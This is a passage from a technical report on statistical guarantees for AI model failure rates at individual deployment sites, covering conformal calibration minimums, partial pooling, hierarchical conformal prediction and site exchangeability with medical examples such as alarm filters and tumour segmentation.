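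Syed and Yasaei measured the effect of skipping the correction. Their filter for intensive-care alarms had 59 possible thresholds, each of which was another chance to pass by luck. When they picked a threshold because its observed rate on the calibration data met a 5% limit, 10 of 15 runs exceeded the limit on new alarms. With a 95% confidence bound but no correction, 3 of 14 runs did. With the correction, none of 14 did, but the filter silenced 57% of false alarms instead of 83%. Checking a single site repeatedly, as device surveillance does, creates the same problem.

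### The minimum calibration size

Conformal methods have a minimum sample size of their own. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend conformal prediction to losses such as the share of a tumour that a model fails to mark. Their procedure looks for the least cautious setting at which

n/(n + 1) × (average loss on the n calibration cases) + B/(n + 1) ≤ a

where a is the limit and B is the largest possible loss. The B/(n + 1) term allows for the next case being as bad as possible. Even if every calibration case has zero loss, this term remains, so n must be at least B/a − 1. With losses of at most 1, a site needs 9 cases for a 10% limit, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

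Below that number, the procedure falls back on its most cautious setting. A diagnostic model has to list every diagnosis as possible, and a tumour model has to mark nearly the whole scan. The guarantee still holds, but the output is useless, so the model might as well leave the case to a person.

This affected many of the hospitals in Shahid's brain-tumour study, where each hospital had between 3 and 255 calibration scans. With five scans, B/(n + 1) is 17%, which is above the 10% limit. Calibrating each hospital separately reduced the number that missed the target from eight of 20 to an average of 1.3. But the regions marked as tumour then averaged 83 times the size of the real tumour, compared with 1.5 times under a shared threshold. Shahid calls the small hospitals' problem "calibration poverty" and proposes borrowing data from the other hospitals.

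A conformal method needs only 999 cases for a 0.1% limit, while the zero-failure formula requires 2,995, because the conformal guarantee is weaker. It holds only on average over possible calibration sets. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, object that a hospital will usually calibrate once and then use the result for many patients. In their test on images of colon tissue with a 90% coverage target, 19% of calibrations with ten images gave less than 85% coverage. The problem disappeared only with 200 images.

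Theory predicts almost the same figure. With ten cases and a 90% target, the cutoff is the highest of the ten scores, and the chance that true coverage is below 85% is 0.85^10, or about 20%. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) gives the chance of coverage below 80% as about 11%. For a site with the minimum 999 cases and a 0.1% limit, the chance that its true rate exceeds the limit is 0.999^999, or 37%. The site needs 2,995 cases to reduce that chance to 5% while keeping the cutoff at the highest score, the same number as in the zero-failure formula.

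If 1,000 sites each calibrate once on ten cases of their own, their average coverage will meet the 90% target, but about 200 of them will have coverage below 85%. The guarantee holds only as an average over sites, even though each site has done its own calibration.

### A small group of alarms

The alarm study also includes a group too small to certify. In the main test, 6% of the alarms had no usable pulse signal for the filter to compare with the heart trace. With the limit set at 5%, the filter silenced 213 alarms in this group, of which 16 (7.5%) were genuine. Among the 6,133 silenced alarms with complete signals, 180 (2.9%) were genuine. Syed and Yasaei trained the model three times with different random starting points, and the overall rate stayed within the limit each time, but the small group's rate exceeded it twice.

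The figure of 213 overstates the evidence because the same alarms recur across the three repetitions. In the worst repetition, the plausible range for the group's rate ran from 3.8% to 18.1%. The dataset doesn't identify hospitals, so the group isn't a site, but a hospital with 6% of a fleet's alarms would have the same shortage of data.

Syed and Yasaei argue that certifying groups this small separately "cannot pay for itself". They didn't run the experiment, but the arithmetic supports them. Their calibration sample had 1,555 alarms, of which about 93 would lack a pulse signal. After the correction for 59 thresholds, no threshold could pass unless the filter silenced at least 138 alarms in the group, none of them genuine, which is more than the group contains. More data wouldn't make the existing threshold pass if the group's true rate is 7.5%. The group would need a stricter threshold,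 or the hospital could choose never to silence alarms that lack a pulse signal. Syed and Yasaei think the second option would sacrifice little, but they describe it as a policy decision rather than a statistical one.

### How long a small site has to wait

The same numbers look very different as waiting times. The table assumes that someone checks every use and that none of them fails.

| Uses per day | 999 cases (conformal minimum) | 2,995 cases (one site, 95%) | 9,899 cases (whole list, 95%) |
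|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 day | 3 days | 10 days |
| 100 | 10 days | 1 month | 3 months |
| 10 | 3 months | 10 months | 2.7 years |
| 1 | 2.7 years | 8 years | 27 years |

A model is unlikely to stay the same for that long. Strictly, the count restarts whenever the developer updates the model or the operator rewrites its instructions, unless somebody can show that the change made no difference. A site with one use a day would probably never finish testing any version.

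The labour is also the same for every site, however much it uses the model. If an expert needs two minutes to check a case, 2,995 cases take about 100 hours. A site with a million uses a year would have to check 0.3% of them, while a site with 3,000 would have to check nearly all of them. The developer could pay for the checking instead and spread the cost over the fleet, but 1,000 sites would require 100,000 hours, or about 50 people working full time for a year.

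A small site can get a looser guarantee sooner. A site with ten uses a day has 300 cases after a month, and if none of them are failures, it can show a failure rate below 1%. This limit is ten times the one the developer quotes for the fleet.

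## Can sites share evidence and each keep a guarantee of its own?

Sites can share evidence to get much better estimates of their failure rates. Shared evidence is harder to use for a limit that has to hold at each particular site, because data from other sites are misleading when a site is unlike them.

### How partial pooling works

A site with 50 tests can estimate its failure rate from those tests alone, or it can take the fleet's rate, which rests on far more data but mostly describes other sites. Partial pooling mixes the two:

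estimate = w × (the site's own rate) + (1 − w) × (the fleet's rate)

The weight w comes from comparing two errors. Let v be the variance of a single test result, which is p(1 − p) for a test that passes or fails. Over n tests, the site's own rate has a sampling variance of v/n. The fleet's rate has almost no sampling noise, but it misses the site's true rate by however much the site differs from the fleet. The average square of that difference is the between-site variance, t². The mix therefore has an expected squared error of

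w² × v/n + (1 − w)² × t²

which is smallest when w = t² / (t² + v/n). Multiplying top and bottom by n/t² gives

w = n / (n + n0), where n0 = v / t²

The estimate is the same as if the site had run n0 extra tests and they had failed at the fleet's rate.

Suppose the fleet's rate is 2% and the sites' true rates have a standard deviation of one percentage point. Then v is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, t² is 0.0001, and n0 is 196. A site with 5 failures in 50 tests has an observed rate of 10% and a weight of 50/246, or about 0.20. Its estimate is 0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 2% = 3.6%.

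Such a large correction makes sense because chance often produces results like this in a large fleet. Even if all 1,000 sites failed on exactly 2% of uses, about three would record five or more failures in 50 tests.

The next table gives the typical error of each method, in percentage points.

| Tests at the site | Weight on its own data | Own data only | Fleet's rate only | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
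| 50 | 20% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 196 | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 84% | 0.44 | 1.0 | 0.40 |

A site with fewer than about n0 tests would do better to use the fleet's rate alone than its own data alone. If the sites differed by half as much, n0 would be four times as large.

Nobody knows t² in advance, but we can estimate it from the spread of the observed rates. If every site in this fleet ran 50 tests, the observed rates would have a variance of about 4.9 squared points. Sampling noise accounts for 3.9 of that, which leaves 1.0 for real differences between sites. Statisticians call this approach *empirical Bayes* because it uses the data to estimate what a Bayesian would otherwise have to assume. Economists use it to estimate the quality of teachers, schools and hospitals (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2020, *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*).

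### When the unusual site really is worse

Suppose the site with 5 failures in 50 has a true rate of 10%. If it repeated the 50 tests many times, the failure rate in its own data would average 10% and typically vary by about 4 points. The partially pooled estimate would average 3.6% and vary by 0.9 points, so it would be precise but far too low. More data from the other sites would make the 2% more exact without correcting this error.

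The formula does badly here because a site at 10% is eight standard deviations above the fleet's mean. Such a site would almost never occur in a fleet with the assumed spread, but the dangerous sites a developer is looking for are the ones that don't fit that spread.

In the early 1970s, the statisticians Bradley Efron and Carl Morris proposed a compromise estimator that shrinks each case towards the group, but never by more than a set distance from its own result. With a cap of one standard error, or 2.0 percentage points here, the estimate for this site would be 8.0% instead of 3.6%. The cap reduces the average gain in accuracy, but it limits how much shrinking can worsen any one site's estimate.

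A developer can also shrink each site's estimated failure rate towards the average for similar sites instead of the whole fleet. This matters most if small sites fail more often. In the earlier fleet where 900 small sites fail on 10% of uses and 100 large ones never fail, the fleet average is 0.1%. Partial pooling would pull the small sites' estimates most strongly towards 0.1%, because those sites have the fewest tests. Grouping sites by size would fix this, but a developer can only group sites by differences it has recorded.

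Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, prefer to borrow very little. They estimate the reliability of software, such as a car's pedestrian detector, separately for each situation (rain at night, for example), then combine the estimates, weighted by how often each situation occurs. Their formula has the same form as partial pooling, but n0 is typically the number of possible outcomes, which is 2 for a test that passes or fails. With a starting assumption of a 2% failure rate, 5 failures in 50 tests would give an estimate of 9.7%. This keeps other sites' results from hiding a bad site's failure rate, but it barely corrects a site's estimate when its test results were good or bad by chance.

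### Intervals that are right on average

To set a limit, a developer needs an interval as well as an estimate. The standard empirical Bayes interval is the partially pooled estimate plus or minus 1.96 times its typical error. For a site with 50 tests, that is plus or minus 1.75 points, less than half the 3.9 points from the site's own data alone. The interval for the site with 5 failures runs from 1.9% to 5.4%.

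In the example fleet, these intervals contain the true rate at about 95% of sites. The chance that a particular site's interval contains its true rate depends heavily on that rate.

| Site's true failure rate | Chance that its 95% interval contains that rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | over 99% |
| 3% | over 99% |
| 4% | 60% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 10% | about 4 in a million |

The intervals still achieve 95% coverage on average because few sites have failure rates above 4%. At those sites, the interval usually lies entirely below the true rate, so the operators who most need a warning are falsely reassured. A 95% success rate over sites can hide failures concentrated at a few of them, just as a low failure rate over uses can.

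How bad this gets depends on how much the method borrows from other sites. Yu and Hoff (2016), in *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage*, studied 919 measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, in homes across 85 Minnesota counties, which correspond to sites here. Their variance estimates give an n0 of only about 7 homes, so the estimate for a county with seven measured homes puts about half the weight on that county's own data. They treated the observed county averages as the truth and simulated 10,000 new surveys. The coverage of empirical Bayes intervals averaged about 95% but ranged from 91% to 98% between counties, and was lowest in the counties furthest from the state average.

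Average coverage can also fall short, because the standard interval assumes that the true rates follow a bell curve. Armstrong and colleagues show that for some other distributions, 95% intervals contain the true rate as little as 74% of the time, averaged over all units. By their rule of thumb, the shortfall stays below 5 percentage points if the weight on a unit's own data is at least 0.3. The example site would need 84 tests to reach that weight.

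Armstrong and colleagues propose a robust interval, which uses a multiplier larger than 1.96 and keeps 95% average coverage whatever the shape of the distribution. In their study of how US neighbourhoods affect children's later incomes, the robust intervals were still only 12% to 25% as long as the ordinary ones. But coverage can be below 95% for an individual neighbourhood. They argue that anyone who uses shrinkage has already put the group's results ahead of the individual's, so it is natural to judge the intervals by average coverage too.

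That is reasonable for a developer deciding which of 1,000 sites to inspect first, because the developer wants the fewest mistakes overall. An operator has only one site, so it doesn't benefit from good coverage at the other 999.

### Hierarchical models in AI evaluations

AI evaluators face a similar choice, because their results come in groups too. An agent may attempt each task several times, and the tasks may belong to wider areas such as coding or biology. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a framework called HiBayES to quantify uncertainty when evaluations are nested, complex and expensive (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). It uses a hierarchical model, which estimates every level together and partially pools the results, so the estimate for a task with few attempts draws partly on results from related tasks. The same kind of model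 would fit a fleet, with sites in place of tasks.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses this kind of model to check whether ending an evaluation early changes its conclusions. It compares full runs of 2,000 trials with the same runs cut off where a stopping rule would have ended them. Some comparisons were undecided, and the paper settled them using a hierarchical model, which shrank them towards the others. This is a sensible way to judge the stopping rule as a whole, but it gives weaker evidence about any one undecided comparison, because that result depends partly on data from the others.

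### Borrowing data with exact coverage at every site

Statisticians can answer the objection about unusual sites, because they can use other sites' data to shorten an interval and still have exactly 95% coverage at every site, whatever its true rate.

Yu and Hoff do this by dividing the interval's 5% error differently. A 95% interval consists of every candidate value that a test at the 5% level would not reject. The usual test rejects a candidate if the site's result is surprisingly high or low compared with it, allowing 2.5% error in each direction. Any other split, such as 4.9% and 0.1%, also gives 95% coverage, and the split can differ between candidates. The site's own data must play no part in choosing the split.

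Yu and Hoff use the other sites' data to choose how to split the 5% between low and high results. For a candidate value well above the fleet's average, they assign nearly all of the 5% to low results, so a result about 1.64 standard errors below the candidate is enough to reject it, instead of 1.96. This makes the interval shorter for sites near the average and longer for sites far from it.

In the radon data, the standard intervals were wider than the new ones in 77 of 82 counties, and 30% wider on average. The new intervals were wider in the other five, which had moderate to large samples and averages some way from the state's. Sharing evidence can therefore make the intervals for unusual counties less precise, but it doesn't invalidate their guarantee.

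The possible gain is limited, however. Armstrong and colleagues cite a 1961 result implying that if a 95% interval must have full coverage at every site, its expected length can't fall by more than about 15%. Running roughly 38% more tests would shorten the interval by the same amount. The radon gain was larger because some counties had only two or three homes, too few to estimate their own variance well. With two homes, the usual multiplier is 12.7 instead of 1.96, and moving the error to one side can lower it to as little as 6.3.

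Even the 15% gain does not apply to a safety limit. An upper limit on a failure rate only has to rule out rates that are too high, and the evidence against those is a low number of failures. The full 5% chance of error is already assigned to low counts, so there is none to shift from high counts. A site still needs 2,995 tests of its own without a failure to show a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, if it assumes nothing about how closely it resembles other sites.

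Bersson and Hoff (2022), in *Optimal Conformal Prediction for Small Areas*, apply the same idea to conformal prediction. They predict the radon level in the next home measured in each county. Using a model fitted to the other counties' data on soil uranium and location, they score how plausible each possible level is given the county's own readings. The prediction interval excludes levels that rank among the least plausible compared with those readings. If the model is wrong, the interval gets longer but keeps its coverage, because coverage depends only on the new home being exchangeable with the county's other homes.

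Their intervals were narrower in 68.3% of counties than conformal intervals based on the county's own readings alone. But they aimed for coverage of only about 67% to 80%, depending on the number of readings. A county with two readings can't support more than 67% coverage, however good the model is, because the new home's score has only three possible positions among the old ones. Borrowing changes the scores but not the number of positions, so a 0.1% limit still requires at least 999 cases.

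### Twenty hospitals and one tumour model

Shahid's brain-tumour study tests several ways of sharing calibration data between real hospitals. It uses 1,251 brain scans from a public collection and a model that marks the tumour in each scan. The target is for the model to miss at most 10% of a tumour's volume on average. Shahid kept the 20 hospitals with at least six patients and randomly split each hospital's scans in half, one half for calibration and the other for testing, using three such splits in total.

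The partial pooling here combines *risk curves*. Each hospital calculates how much tumour the model would miss at each of 200 thresholds and sends only those 200 numbers to a central server, so no scans leave the hospital. The server averages the hospital's curve with the fleet's, giving the hospital's curve a weight of n/(n + n0). It then adds a safety margin, which is larger for hospitals with little data, and picks a threshold for each hospital. Shahid also tried a much simpler method, in which each hospital finds its own threshold and they all use the average of those thresholds.

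| Method | Hospitals over the 10% limit, of 20 | Tumour missed at the worst hospital | Marked region, relative to the tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold from all scans pooled | 8.0 | 17.8% | 1.5 times |
| A separate threshold at each hospital | 1.3 | 11.1% | 83 times |
| Partial pooling, n0 = 9 | 1.3 | 11.2% | 29 times |
| Partial pooling, n0 = 19 | 2.7 | 12.5% | 2.0 times |
| Average threshold, weighted by scans | 8.3 | 18.6% | 1.4 times |
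| Average threshold, hospitals weighted equally | 1.7 | 11.3% | 2.3 times |

Partial pooling with n0 = 19 cuts the number of failing hospitals by two-thirds and keeps the marked region small enough for a doctor to review. The equal-site average does about as well and uses only one number from each hospital. The difference between 2.7 and 1.7 failing hospitals is too small to rank the two methods, because results varied by about that much between the three splits.

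Both methods seem to work mostly by being more cautious, and only partly by learning about individual hospitals. Hospitals with too few scans to calibrate are stuck at the most cautious setting, and an equal average moves everyone's threshold toward that setting. A weighted average gives these hospitals little influence. If every hospital had hundreds of scans, this effect would largely disappear. In partial pooling, the safety margin adds caution in a similar way. Without it, between 8.0 and 9.3 hospitals fail, no better than with full pooling. By Shahid's formula with n0 = 19, the margin for a hospital with five calibration scans is about 3.6 percentage points, so missed tumour on its mixed curve must be below 6.4% for it to pass.

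Size alone didn't protect a hospital from a high miss rate under the pooled threshold. One of the largest, with 382 patients and 30% of the data, had 15.0% of tumour missed, even though its data strongly influenced the threshold.

Shahid also chose thresholds to make the marked regions as small as possible while keeping the average risk over patients at 10%. The optimiser met this target by exceeding the limit at small, difficult hospitals. On average, 12.3 of the 20 hospitals were over the limit, and the worst missed 35.1% of tumour. A developer that tunes its system against a fleet-average limit could unintentionally do the same.

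The study covers one collection of scans and one model. It does not prove that partial pooling meets the limit at each hospital, and Shahid chose n0 = 19 after looking at how different values performed on the same data. The smallest hospitals had only about three test scans, so the counts of failing hospitals are noisy, and some hospitals would exceed 10% by chance under any method. The result of 2.7 failures in 20 is encouraging evidence about the method, but a hospital that wants a guarantee can learn little from it about whether it is among the failures.

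### Training a model for every site

Sites can share far more evidence when a developer trains a model than when it checks one. *Multi-distribution learning* is the study of how much data it takes to train a model for the worst of k sites. The model's worst-site error should be within a small margin e of the lowest that any single model of the same kind could reach. The amount of data needed depends on d, the VC dimension, which measures how flexible that kind of model is.

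Training a separate model for each of k sites takes about d × k / e² labelled examples, leaving out constants and logarithms. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proves that a joint method needs about (d + k) / e². For 1,000 sites and a d of 10,000, the joint method needs about 900 times fewer examples.

The savings come from choosing the data during training. In *On-Demand Sampling*, Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao treat the task as a game between two players. One player adjusts the model to reduce its errors, while the other shifts weight to the sites where the model performs worst, and the next examples come mainly from those sites. A developer that collects all its data in one batch loses these savings, but collecting in several rounds takes time. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, give a method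 that needs about √k rounds of collection for k sites, or roughly 32 for 1,000 sites. The method of Zhang and colleagues also requires a randomised model, which chooses at random between several versions. They prove that a single fixed version can need much more data.

The result guarantees an error within e of the best achievable, which is still not a safety limit. If the best possible model fails on 3% of uses at the hardest site, the guaranteed error is at most 3% plus e.

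Other research lets each site have its own model. In *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021) compare training one shared model on all sites' data with training a separate model on each site's data. They prove that one of the two always matches the best possible worst-case performance, up to a constant factor. The shared model is better when the differences between sites are small compared with the noise in one site's data. This is essentially the comparison between n and n0.

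The theorem does not show the benefit of partial pooling because that benefit falls within its constant factor. In the earlier table, partial pooling at 196 tests reduces the typical error from 1.0 to 0.7, which halves the squared error. This is the largest improvement over the better simple method possible in that calculation, and it might matter to a hospital. The theorem also covers models such as logistic regression, but not the neural networks behind language models.

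The number of examples needed for checking doesn't shrink in the same way. In the formula (d + k) / e², the sites share d/e² examples, but each still adds about 1/e² of its own. If a model with no errors exists, each site adds only about 1/e examples, or 1,000 for a margin of 0.1%, which is the same order of magnitude as the 2,995 clean tests.

*Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) separates the data needed for training from the data needed for testing. Its method trains a model on a mixture of data from all the sites and tests it at each one. After each round, at least half the remaining sites have a good enough model, so the method sets those aside and trains again for the rest. Training takes about as much data as it would for a single site. Each site needs about (e + h) / e² tests, where e is the margin and h is the share of labels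 that are wrong. With a margin of 1%, that is about 100 tests per site if every label is correct and about 1,100 if 10% are wrong.

They also prove that, in the setting they analyse, no method of checking k sites can do substantially better than testing each one separately. Suppose the model is fine at all but one of 1,000 sites, and nobody knows which. Clean results from 999 sites are no evidence that the model is fine at the last one, so the developer has to take enough samples from every site to find the bad one.

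## What can be promised to a site that has never been tested?

A developer can promise an untested site that it will probably be within a limit if the tested sites were a large enough random sample. A 95% probability requires at least 19 tested sites, however many cases each one supplies.

### Why sites count for more than cases

Cases from one site resemble each other because they share staff, equipment, instructions and a local mix of patients. Statisticians measure this with the within-site correlation r, which is the share of all variation between cases that comes from differences between sites. If every site supplies m cases, the variance of the overall average is larger than it would be with the same number of independent cases, by a factor called the *design effect*:

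1 + (m − 1) × r

With 100 sites, 1,000 cases per site, and an r of 0.01, the design effect is 10.99. The 100,000 cases therefore give about as much information about the average as 9,100 independent ones.

| Sites | Cases per site | Total cases | Equivalent independent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 9,100 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 50,300 |

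A site can count for at most 1/r cases, which is 100 here. Even in the fleet used to explain partial pooling, where r is only about 0.005, the limit is 196 cases per site.

To learn how often sites exceed a limit, the developer has to count the sites that do, because even a perfectly known average doesn't give that frequency. The zero-failure formula works here too. If more than 5% of sites were over the limit, the chance that 59 randomly drawn sites would all be within it would be less than 5% (0.95^59 ≈ 0.048).

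The developer has to test the sampled sites, and a site over the limit can pass by luck. Suppose each sampled site must complete 2,995 tests without a failure, the number required for a 0.1% limit. A site over the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing, which raises the number of sites needed from 59 to 62. The total is about 186,000 tests, a sixteenth of what it takes to test all 1,000 sites separately. A fleet of 100,000 sites would need the same total. The developer has to accept that up to 5% of sites may be over the limit and that it won't know which ones. Even if every site failed on only one use in 100,000, there would be only about a 16% chance that all 62 passed.

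### The range of results at a new site

Medical researchers face the same problem when they combine studies from different hospitals. A *random-effects meta-analysis* treats each study's true result as a draw from a population of possible results, and it can produce two very different intervals. The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average:

average ± c × SE

Here SE is the standard error of the average and c is a multiplier close to 2. The *prediction interval* is a range for the true result in a new setting, so it also includes the between-site variance t²:

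average ± c × √(t² + SE²)

*AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.913 across 34 studies. The 95% confidence interval for that average ran from 0.887 to 0.933, but the prediction interval ran from 0.660 to 0.983, a range from weak to nearly perfect performance.

The calculation uses a logit scale, ln(A / (1 − A)) for an AUROC of A, so that no interval can extend past an AUROC of 1. On that scale, the average is 2.35, t² is 0.665, and the published confidence interval implies an SE of about 0.14. With 34 studies, c is 2.03. The margin for the average is 2.03 × 0.14, or 0.29. For a new setting it is 2.03 × √(0.665 + 0.020), or 1.68. The range for a new setting is therefore 0.67 to 4.03, which converts back to AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.98.

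Almost all of that width comes from the 0.665. With thousands of similar studies, the confidence interval would shrink nearly to a point, but the prediction interval would still run from about 0.68 to 0.98. By the same formula, about one in eight new settings would have an AUROC below 0.80.

This range is probably too wide for any single model. The 34 studies tested different models and used different prediction windows, so the range reflects those differences as well as differences between hospitals. The updated Epic model, which four health systems had each fine-tuned, ranged only from 0.82 to 0.92. But the average may be too high, because most of the studies were retrospective and some reported several models, from which the reviewers could take the best clinically relevant one. Several studies also used the same public patient records. When the reviewers kept one study per public dataset,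 22 studies remained and the prediction interval barely changed (0.683 to 0.985).

### Conformal prediction for an unseen site

The prediction interval assumes that true results follow a bell curve on the logit scale. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) introduced hierarchical conformal prediction, which does not need this assumption. The method uses the same scores as ordinary conformal prediction but sets the cutoff differently.

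With K calibration sites, each site gets a weight of 1/(K + 1), split equally among its cases. A hospital with 10,000 cases therefore has no more influence than one with 50. The remaining 1/(K + 1) stands for the unseen site. Its scores are unknown, so the method treats them as infinitely high. The cutoff is the lowest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − a, where a is the permitted error rate.

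To see why this works, suppose we already had the scores for the new site's cases. If all K + 1 sites are exchangeable, the new site is equally likely to be any of them, so its next case is like a random case from a randomly chosen site. Such a case scores within the weighted cutoff with probability at least 1 − a. We don't actually know the new site's scores, but replacing them with infinity can only raise the cutoff, so the guarantee still holds.

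The reserved share also sets a minimum number of sites. For the cutoff to be finite, the total weight of the known scores, K/(K + 1), must be at least 1 − a, so K must be at least 1/a − 1. That means 9 sites for a 10% error rate, 19 for 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With 18 sites, the reserved share is 1/19, or 5.3%, which exceeds a 5% error rate, so the cutoff is infinite and every set contains every possible answer, however many cases those sites supply.

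An earlier method makes it easier to see where the minimum comes from. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) draws one case at random from each site and applies ordinary conformal prediction to those cases, so the sample size is the number of sites. This is valid, but it leaves most of the data unused, and the prediction set can change noticeably depending on which cases are drawn.

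Lee, Barber and Willett measured the effect of the reserved share in simulations with an 80% coverage target. With ten calibration groups of two cases each, their method covered 85.5% of new cases, while a version without the reserved share covered 76.6%. With 50 groups of five cases, the figures were 81.3% and 79.5%.

### What the probability averages over

A 95% guarantee of this kind averages over the random choice of the new site as well as over the cases at that site. It holds if every site has 95% coverage, but it also holds if one site in twenty has no coverage and the rest have full coverage.

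*Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) separates the two kinds of chance, across sites and across cases. Its method first finds the cutoff that each tested site would need to cover a share 1 − a of its own cases. It then picks a cutoff high enough for a share 1 − d of sites. This guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − d, the prediction sets will cover at least 1 − a of the new site's cases, which is the same form as the new-site guarantee in the running example. For a 0.1% error rate and a 95% probability, the method needs at least 19 sites with 999 cases each.

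The zero-failure test requires 62 sites with 2,995 clean tests each. The conformal method needs far less evidence for two reasons. First, its guarantee averages over possible calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can leave more than 5% of sites over the limit. Second, it can meet its target by enlarging the prediction sets, whereas the zero-failure test measures the model as it is.

A hospital about to install a model would like a stronger promise, one that holds whatever the hospital is like. Duchi and colleagues show that this is essentially impossible without assumptions about how sites behave. Their argument extends older proofs that a method can't guarantee coverage for every individual input unless its intervals are usually infinitely wide. A hospital might be unlike any in the calibration data, and only a prediction set containing nearly every answer would be safe in all such hospitals.

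### Adding a few early cases

A new site usually produces some labelled cases soon after it starts. The original hierarchical method can't use them, and there may be too few for the site to calibrate on its own. In August 2026, Mallick and colleagues published a version that combines these cases with data from the other sites.

The method uses half of the early cases to adjust the model's predictions to the new site, and it makes the same kind of adjustment at each calibration site. It adds the other half to the calibration data. The new site's sample is incomplete, so its size isn't comparable with the others'. The method therefore picks another site at random, assigns its size to the new site, and removes that other site from the calibration data. It then spreads the new site's weight over that number of cases, and only the ones that haven't arrived yet count as infinitely high.

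With ten calibration sites and a 5% error rate, the original method always gives infinite intervals, because the reserved share, 1/11, is larger than 5%. In a simulated fleet with 21 cases per site, the new version gives finite intervals once the new site has 14 early cases.

The method also worked well on census data, where the task was to predict the incomes of recent immigrants in an area of California from data on 20 other areas. The target was 90% coverage.

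| Early cases from the new area | Average width of the interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Original method, which can't use them | $531,000 | 98.3% |
| 5 | $316,000 | 97.0% |
| 20 | $175,000 | 93.8% |

Twenty early cases cut the interval width by 67%. Ordinary conformal prediction, using the same 20 cases and no data from other areas, gave intervals averaging $211,000 wide. With 15 or fewer cases, its intervals were infinite.

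The guarantee is still an average over sites. It also assumes that a site's size is independent of how the model behaves there, which is false in any fleet where small sites fail more often. Mallick and colleagues found that moderate violations of this assumption did little damage in their experiments, but the proof no longer applies when it is violated. For hospitals, early cases also have to resemble later ones, but the first weeks with a new tool may not be typical.

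### When the new site isn't a random draw

Every promise so far assumes that the sites are exchangeable, but developers rarely choose test sites at random. A hospital that volunteers for a trial probably has staff who can run one, and those staff may also catch more of the model's mistakes.

Early users differ from later ones in the same way. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that 54% of major teaching hospitals had generative AI in their record systems in 2024, compared with 26% of non-teaching hospitals. The figures were 39% for members of hospital groups and 16% for independent hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that the share of all hospitals with generative AI rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025.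 About half of the 2025 users were therefore new, and evidence from the earlier users would have over-represented teaching hospitals.

Published tests are also concentrated in a few countries. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (Lee, In and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 publications on models that predict breathing problems around surgery. Only nine tested a model on data from an independent institution. Of 63 study entries, 37 were single-centre and 33 used data from China. These studies provide little evidence of how a model would perform at a rural hospital in Kenya, and adding more patients from the same centres wouldn't change that.

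Differences in equipment can also break exchangeability. In brain imaging, *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026) notes that centres differ in scanner strength, manufacturers' settings and patients.

Coverage can fall far below its target at a new site. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) describes five kidney-disease models with a coverage target of 90%. Their coverage ranged from 80% to 98% on test cases from the original dataset, but only from 21% to 25% on a sample from MIMIC-IV, a database from a different hospital. One of the models still gave a single answer for every patient in that sample, so its output showed no sign of the problem. The MIMIC-IV sample was a deliberate stress test, and a drop this large is probably unusual.

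A new site can also be another unit in the same hospital. You et al. studied six care units within one hospital, each time calibrating on one unit and testing on another. With logistic regression and a single threshold, coverage in the worse patient group was off by an average of 8.3 percentage points, compared with 4.0 in their test across hospitals. The units may differ more than the hospitals do, but some of the difference between these figures probably comes from calibrating on one unit instead of about eight hospitals.

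If 30% of new sites are of a kind that nobody has tested, a 95% promise applies only to the other 70%. The guaranteed probability for a new site then falls to 0.70 × 95%, or 66.5%.

Statisticians can partly correct for differences between a new site's patients and those in the calibration data by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new site's patients. This requires only unlabelled data from that site. The correction fails if similar patients have different outcomes there, for example because the hospital treats them earlier. It also can't account for kinds of patients missing from the calibration data. A developer that knows all its customers can more simply draw test sites at random from the customer list, with separate draws for small, rural and foreign sites, and pay the selected sites to take part.

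### Checking the model at the site itself

The practical way to deal with an unusual site is to test the model there. In *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, Bennett, Johnson and colleagues (2025) describe growing calls for each clinic to test a model before using it and to repeat the test afterwards. They note that a model that succeeds at one outside hospital may not succeed at another.

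A hospital can do the first check as a *silent trial*. The model runs on live patients, but staff don't see its output, and the hospital later compares the predictions with what happened. Because staff can't act on the predictions, the model's mistakes don't affect patients. The comparison is also more reliable, since a doctor who acts on a correct warning may prevent the event and make the warning look like a false alarm. A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to the model, so problems such as ignored alerts appear only after launch.

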